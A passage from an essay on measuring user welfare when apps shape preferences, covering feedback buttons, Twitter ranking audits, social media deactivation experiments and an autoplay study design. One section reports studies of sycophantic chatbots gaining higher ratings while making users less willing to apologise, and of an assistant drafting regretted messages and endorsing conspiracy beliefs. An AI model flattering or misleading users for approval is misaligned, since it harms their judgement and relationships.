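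Feedback can break each condition. Long-standing users may stop pressing the button because it never seemed to help. If they press it on only 5% of unwanted clips and the company still assumes 10%, two presses in 200 clips will suggest that users valued 90% of the clips, when they valued only 80%. Or Dana may press it after an hour of pranks because she enjoys them too much. The press then does not mean that she gets nothing from the clip, and its meaning depends on how long she has been watching. Pressing the button also changes what the app shows her next week, and so what she does then. The second condition can therefore hold for a single notification and fail over a month.

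Even a perfect anchor would track only present preferences. If Dana comes to like pranks and no longer presses the button, the model will correctly infer that she values them now. The method also can't show whether people get more from the app this year than last, because the designer fixes the overall share of valued items in advance. Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that could support such a measure, including whether it predicts survey answers and whether users complain or leave once a company adopts it. They tested only whether the inferred values fit together sensibly.

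### Ranking by what people say they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and a different team asked 806 Twitter users directly whether they wanted more tweets like the ones they saw. Each user saw, in random order, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, all collected in February 2023.

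Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one users said they preferred.

The team then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, but it was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines, and the two did not differ significantly in how they made people feel about either party.

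Users necessarily preferred the third timeline, since the team had built it from their answers. The audit did not test whether they would be better off after a month of it. Their answers also came after years of using Twitter, and its ranking may already have influenced what they wanted to see.

### Paying people to leave

To measure what a platform is worth to its users, researchers often ask them how much money they would need to give it up. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents said whether they would accept each sum on a list to deactivate Instagram for a month. The researchers selected one respondent in 100 and one row of the list at random, and paid the sum in that row if the person had accepted it and then stayed off Instagram. Respondents who exaggerated how much they needed could not raise the sum, and might have lost an offer they would have liked.

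The value people put on a platform depends on whether they have been using it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), 580 people were in this group and 1,081 in the control group. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported higher wellbeing. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group and valued it less.

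Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual valuations may overstate what Facebook is worth to people. This follows if the break taught people what life without Facebook is like. If it only weakened a habit, or made them want Facebook less, there is no more reason to trust the later valuation than the earlier one. Taking a break is also behaviour, and can itself change preferences. After four weeks without the app, Omar would want about 2.9 hours a week, well below the five he wanted before autoplay. The rise in wellbeing is more useful evidence because it does not require a choice between the two valuations. But people knew they had left Facebook, and some may have expected to feel better.

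Payments have another weakness, unrelated to changing preferences. Someone who quits a platform while everyone else stays misses what the others are doing there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students about three ways of leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The table gives the average answers of active users.

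| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants to receive $55 | Wants to receive $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked all other participants at the university to leave too | Wants to receive $39 | Wants to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for their whole campus, including themselves, to stop using the platform. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, the average student wanted to keep them in every case, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result. The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that fear of missing out was the main reason people gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone. It was the main motive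 for 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

The size of the trap is uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt that the deactivation would happen probably did not create the effect. But only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than were willing to pay for a month without it on campus. Some may have wanted only a temporary break from the app.

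Each student's choice setting includes other people's use of the app. An experimenter who takes the app away from a few individuals leaves other people's use unchanged, so the experimenter will count the harm of missing out as a benefit of the app.

### Ratings of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants often train them on users' immediate ratings, which can favour answers that serve users badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that treated the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot treated their behaviour as justified rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt about one point more in the right on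 a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, gave similar results.

This is good evidence that ratings can rise while people become less willing to make peace, but weaker evidence that flattery harms them. The comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault, so a neutral adviser might have done better or worse than either chatbot. Some participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anybody later apologised.

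In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations were not assigned at random, so the difference may arise because people who talk about their relationships rate more generously than people who ask about code.

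The study also shows that regret is a useful measure in some cases but not others. In about 50 cases, users sent a message that the assistant had drafted, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." In about 50 others, users adopted a conspiracy theory or similar belief that the assistant had endorsed, and acted on it. Some lost money or ended relationships, yet most still held the belief and expressed no regret. Asking users later whether they regretted their actions would identify many in the first group but few in the second, who would judge those actions by their new belief. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell who later changed their mind.

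Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, measured loneliness, an outcome that does not depend on whether users approve of the assistant. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Mood and general wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

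Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some in the two-week group said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Ratings of ChatGPT's answers would not capture this, because a user can fairly give a recipe a thumbs-up without considering that it replaced a phone call to a parent.

The experiment admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who value it most were probably missing. Zhao and colleagues also planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, so the exact size of the effect they found is uncertain. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported much less AI use than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference in use.

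### A study design

If the company wants to know whether autoplay is good for new users, it should first write down which standard of welfare it will apply and what result would make it drop autoplay. For example, it could commit to dropping it if people watch more than they want to, judged by both their earlier and their later preferences, or if they lose more than ten minutes of sleep a night. This prevents the company from looking at the results and then choosing the standard that favours autoplay. Committing in advance costs little money, but the company may have to accept an unwelcome answer, and doing so doesn't establish that the standard is the right one.

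Next, the company recruits people who have never used the app. It asks how many hours a week they would like to spend on it, what they would give up for those hours, and whether they would mind coming to want more. Their answers give the company an earlier preference to compare with the later one. But newcomers may have little idea what they want, and other apps may already have influenced their tastes. The questions could also make people watch their own habits more closely. The company can measure that effect by questioning only a random half of the newcomers, but it would then have earlier answers from half as many people.

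For ten weeks, the company then turns autoplay on for a random half of the newcomers and leaves it off for the rest, so that earlier differences between people cannot explain the result. Withholding the whole app would instead test the effect of quitting, but most Facebook users who want to cut down have narrower aims, such as less scrolling, as *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* points out.

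Dropout can undo the benefit of randomising. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn $80 instead of $5.71 for staying off AI. The company should therefore pay both groups the same. If friends influence one another, it should also assign autoplay by campus rather than by person, which requires many campuses. Neither version can separate the effect of extra viewing from any direct effect of autoplay, such as the effect of its previews.

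After ten weeks, the company puts everyone in the same setting, waits, and asks the same questions again. It also offers to sell both groups hours of video on another device. Any remaining difference cannot come from autoplay prompting people at that moment, but its size depends heavily on the length and kind of break. If everybody follows Omar's rule, the autoplay group wants 1.3 hours more than the other group at the end of the ten weeks. Two weeks with autoplay off for everyone reduces this to about 1.1 hours, while four weeks without the app reduces it to 0.3. If the hours people want have a standard deviation of five, the company needs about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.1-hour difference, and about 4,000 for the 0.3-hour difference. A complete break weakens habits more, but it also reduces the change in preference that the company is trying to measure. Even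 then, a habit that outlasts the break could still be mistaken for a preference.

Throughout the study, the company also records outcomes that do not depend on what people want, such as sleep, measured by a wristband, and time spent with friends, recorded in a daily diary. These show whether users' lives have changed in ways that someone with altered preferences might not mention. Such effects tend to be small, and with a single measurement per person, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group. The recorded outcomes will also omit some things that affect welfare. Autoplay might reduce someone's sleep by eight minutes and give them half an hour they truly enjoy, and the wristband data can't determine whether the enjoyment outweighs the lost sleep.

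Autoplay might also leave sleep and friendships unchanged, while people come to want seven hours a week and watch exactly that much. Under the rule in the example, the company would then keep autoplay. Someone who thinks only the earlier preference counts could accept every measurement and still say the company should not keep it.
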